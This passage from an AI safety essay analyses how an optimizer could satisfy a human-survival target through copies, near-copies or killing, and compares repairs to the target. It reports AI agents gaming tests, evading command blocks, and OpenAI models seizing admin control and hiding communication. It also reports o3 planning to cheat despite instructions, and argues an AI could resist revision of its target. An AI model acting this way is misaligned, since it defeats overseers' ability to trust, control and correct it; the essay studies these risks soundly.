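The optimizer could also score higher by creating very strange people. Negishi and colleagues compared seven programs that invent crystals, and the one with the highest average novelty seems to have achieved it largely by producing crystals that could hardly exist. Of its five most novel crystals, one failed a basic test of chemical validity and three more were probably unstable. A program that maximised human variety could create the most extreme bodies and minds that still met the definition of "human", whether or not anyone would want to have them.

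Adding other goals to the score does not guarantee variety either. Negishi and colleagues trained another program to maximise a combined score for stability, uniqueness and novelty. Its next 10,000 crystals had only 287 different chemical compositions, and 900 of the crystals were the same combination of caesium and mercury. Giving uniqueness ten times the weight raised the number of compositions to 1,980, still far below the 6,807 the program produced under its original reward.

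They suggest that the trouble arose partly because the score compared crystals only within batches of 160, which let the program repeat itself from one batch to the next. A survival target that tested each town separately would have the same flaw, because the optimizer could fill every town in the world with copies of the same few thousand people.

A floor avoids some of this, because the optimizer gains nothing by exceeding it. But if the population is below the floor, removing ordinary people may still be the easiest way to reach it.

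### A floor on genetic variety

A target could use the conservation indicator and require an effective population size (Ne) above 500. The test would be useless if Ne were estimated from a headcount, because copies add to the headcount. Even an accurate measure of Ne would detect the five-person world only when the replacement happened.

The floor would also allow a great deal of copying. Five hundred unrelated people with 16 million copies each would make a population of 8 billion. That population could meet a floor of 500 without any trickery, although more than 99.99999% of the people alive today would be missing.

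A minimum for surviving alleles (the different versions of a gene) would be harder to meet. Suppose the target requires the survival of 99% of the alleles that now have a frequency of 0.1%. A random group of about 2,300 people would be expected to carry enough of them, and an optimizer that chose people for their genes would need fewer. It could then make about 3.5 million copies of each of the 2,300. The requirement would therefore give most people almost no protection, even though it would protect human DNA well.

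A genetic diversity requirement cannot measure variety among emulations, because they have no genes. If emulations count as human, the target needs a separate test of how much their minds differ.

### Banning copies

The designers could instead forbid the optimizer to make copies of anyone. If they defined a copy broadly enough to include edited clones and emulations, the ban would block every version of the five-person world described so far. Officials could also check for violations by looking for cloning laboratories and brain scanners, without measuring how similar people are.

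But an optimizer could produce a rather uniform population without copying. It could create 8 billion embryos from the eggs and sperm of five people. Each child would have a new mixture of genes, so none would be a clone, but all their alleles would come from the five founders. The optimizer could then raise them all the same way. If the criterion banned using so few parents, the optimizer could use slightly more.

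The ban would also forbid some copying that people might welcome. After a pandemic with five survivors, clones made from stored cells of the dead could bring back lost genetic variety, as Willa's clones did for the ferrets. If someone broke the ban, the clones would still be people, so the ban would have to cover making copies but not keeping them alive.

A ban on copying does not protect anyone who is alive now. If the target is a million people, the optimizer could keep a million alive and let everyone else die without making any copies.

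### Capping deaths

A cap on deaths closes part of that gap. It prevents fast replacement, but not slow killing or succession.

A cap on total deaths over several centuries might even encourage succession. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so an optimizer could stay within the cap by preventing births. Counting only killings would remove that incentive, but the optimizer could then let people die of diseases it was able to cure.

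The designers might allow only as many deaths as would have happened without the optimizer. Nobody can observe that number, so it must be estimated. If the optimizer makes the estimate, it can raise the limit by falsely predicting a deadly plague.

### Naming the people now alive

The most direct protection is to list everyone alive today and require that they still be alive at the end. Copies of five people cannot count as the other 8 billion, so this requirement blocks replacement regardless of how much anyone values variety.

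A criterion that lists people by name works only if people agree on how to tell whether a named person is still alive. A woman's clone would pass a DNA test in her place. A full duplicate, and perhaps an emulation, would pass a test of memory and character. If emulations passed, the optimizer could scan everyone, destroy their bodies and run 8 billion emulations. On Parfit's view this might be about as good as ordinary survival, while others would regard it as the death of everyone on the list. Requiring the same living body rules out emulations, but an unconscious body in a hospital bed would still pass.

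Branching makes the list harder to apply. If a woman has two exact duplicates and her original body dies, the psychological criterion implies that neither duplicate is her, because continuity has branched. She would count as a loss under the target even though two people remember her life, but she would not if she had only one duplicate.

Time is another problem. The strict requirement would fail on the first day. The softer version, that nobody may die earlier than they otherwise would, needs the same kind of estimate as a cap on deaths. After about 120 years, nearly everyone on the list would be dead, and the optimizer could then fill the world with copies.

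The designers could add every newborn child to the list. That would protect later generations from being killed, but if clones are also added at birth, succession by clones would still satisfy the criterion. Leaving clones out would deny them the protection that other children get.

A list of names also sets no conditions on how people live. An optimizer that had to keep 8 billion named people alive might forbid mountaineering, motorcycles and surgery with any avoidable risk, and keep people alive who were begging to die. It might lock each person in a room with good medical care if that were the safest arrangement.

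### The nearest unblocked strategy

These repairs tend to fail because the optimizer moves from the forbidden solution to a similar one that the new wording does not cover. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. The new solution is often close to the old one because it keeps nearly all the features that made the old one score well. If the designers ban exact clones, the optimizer produces clones with a few edits. If they then require larger differences, it may produce siblings from a handful of parents.

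AI agents already do something like this when they cheat on tests. Rogero describes how Qwen, a Chinese AI team, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In a more serious case, OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI removed that control and patched the weaknesses, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

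Patching the criterion can still be worthwhile. Rogero reports general agreement that tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating. But the developers using such tests could watch what their agents did and try again, whereas a survival target might have to work the first time.

Someone who favours a simple target could reply that a minimum bar need not prevent every exploit if the system has other goals. For example, a hospital might require that no more than 2% of a surgeon's patients die. A surgeon could meet this requirement by operating only on healthy people. The rule may still be useful, because it only has to catch poor work and most surgeons have other reasons to treat the sick.

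This reply is strong if the AI's other goals would lead it to protect people anyway. The survival target would then catch mistakes, and the AI would have no reason to look for a way around it. The reply is much weaker if the AI wants to cover the planet in computers and treats the target as an obstacle. Such an AI would gain from every weakness in the wording, so the target might be nearly useless as a safeguard against it.

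### Asking for what was meant

No list of forbidden solutions will be complete, so the designers could add an instruction to follow the target's intended meaning. The instruction would help only if the AI obeyed it.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small test of such instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, which is to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model (*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*). METR ran the original prompt 20 times, then another 20 times with each of four added instructions, and recorded how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. Rogero's September 2026 report for MIRI gives the percentages.

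| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 16 | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 14 | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 14 | 70% |

The cheating rate was higher when the instructions asked for the intended methods than when there was no instruction, but the difference is only three runs and could easily be chance. None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. Ignorance of what the user wanted does not seem to explain this. After o3 had planned to cheat on another programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

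METR chose a task on which o3 cheated unusually often. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in RE-Bench, the set that includes Optimize LLM Foundry, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring function there. An AI given a written survival target could also read exactly what it had to satisfy. METR adds that o3 could probably tell that the story about Alzheimer's disease was made up, and that it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

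Later results are more mixed. Clear instructions sharply reduced gaming in Nishimura-Gasparian's sales task and in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, and the best models in Gray Swan's December 2026 test cheated far less often than o3 did here. But METR found that, in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a version of o3 was trained with information about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on.

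Developers can try to train the habit away, but METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. In another method, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the score is allowed, so that it is still following instructions when it does. Rogero reports that this has been more successful, although nobody understands well why it works and researchers have found gaps in it.

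Even a perfectly obedient AI would have to work out what the designers meant. They surely didn't mean five people copied 1.6 billion times each. But they may never have thought about whether emulations should count, or whether a disaster's last survivors should be cloned, so they may have had no intention on these points for the AI to find. People who have thought about such questions disagree, as MacAskill and Thornley do about whether variety matters in itself.

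### Leaving people able to change the target

If the designers cannot foresee every case, they could require the AI to let people stop it and revise the target. A vague or mistaken target is much less dangerous if somebody can correct it in time. Succession would take a lifetime, so people would have decades to object, and restoration could begin with a few clones and a public debate.

If people are replaced quickly, there is almost no time to revise the target. People also have to notice that something is wrong, and OpenAI learned of its models' two months of unauthorised activity only when a system crashed. An AI that treats the present target as all that matters would also have a reason to prevent any revision, because a new target would probably make it worse at meeting the old one.

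Copying could also corrupt the correction process. If everyone has a vote, an optimizer could copy people who approve of what it is doing. Five contented originals with 1.6 billion copies each would give it 8 billion votes, all of which could be sincere. Giving each original a single vote would deny the copies equal standing, so people have to use their power to object before the copying starts. An AI could be required to get the agreement of the people alive at the time before it made any large change to the population. That would help block all three routes to the five-person world, provided people understood what they were agreeing to and the AI did not manipulate them.

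### The repairs compared

| Repair | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| N distinct humans | Exact copies | Copies with trivial edits |
| Effective number of people, ignoring similarity | A few originals with exact copies | Near-copies, and a world with just enough originals |
| Effective number of people, allowing for similarity | Near-copies, if the scale is well chosen | Loss of any difference the scale omits; strange people, if the score is maximised |
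| Floor on genetic Ne | Sudden replacement by copies of five people | Copies of 500 people, loss of rare alleles, uniform minds |
| Ban on copying | Clones, duplicates and emulations | Billions of children from a few parents, and deaths without replacement |
| Cap on deaths | Fast killing | Slow killing and succession |
| Naming the people now alive | Replacement by copies of other people | Disputed forms of survival, miserable lives, and anything after the list lapses |
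| Instruction to follow the intended meaning | Solutions the designers clearly did not want, if the AI obeys | Cases the designers never considered, and disobedience |
| People able to revise the target | Harmful changes that people notice in time | Fast or hidden changes, and approval from copied voters |
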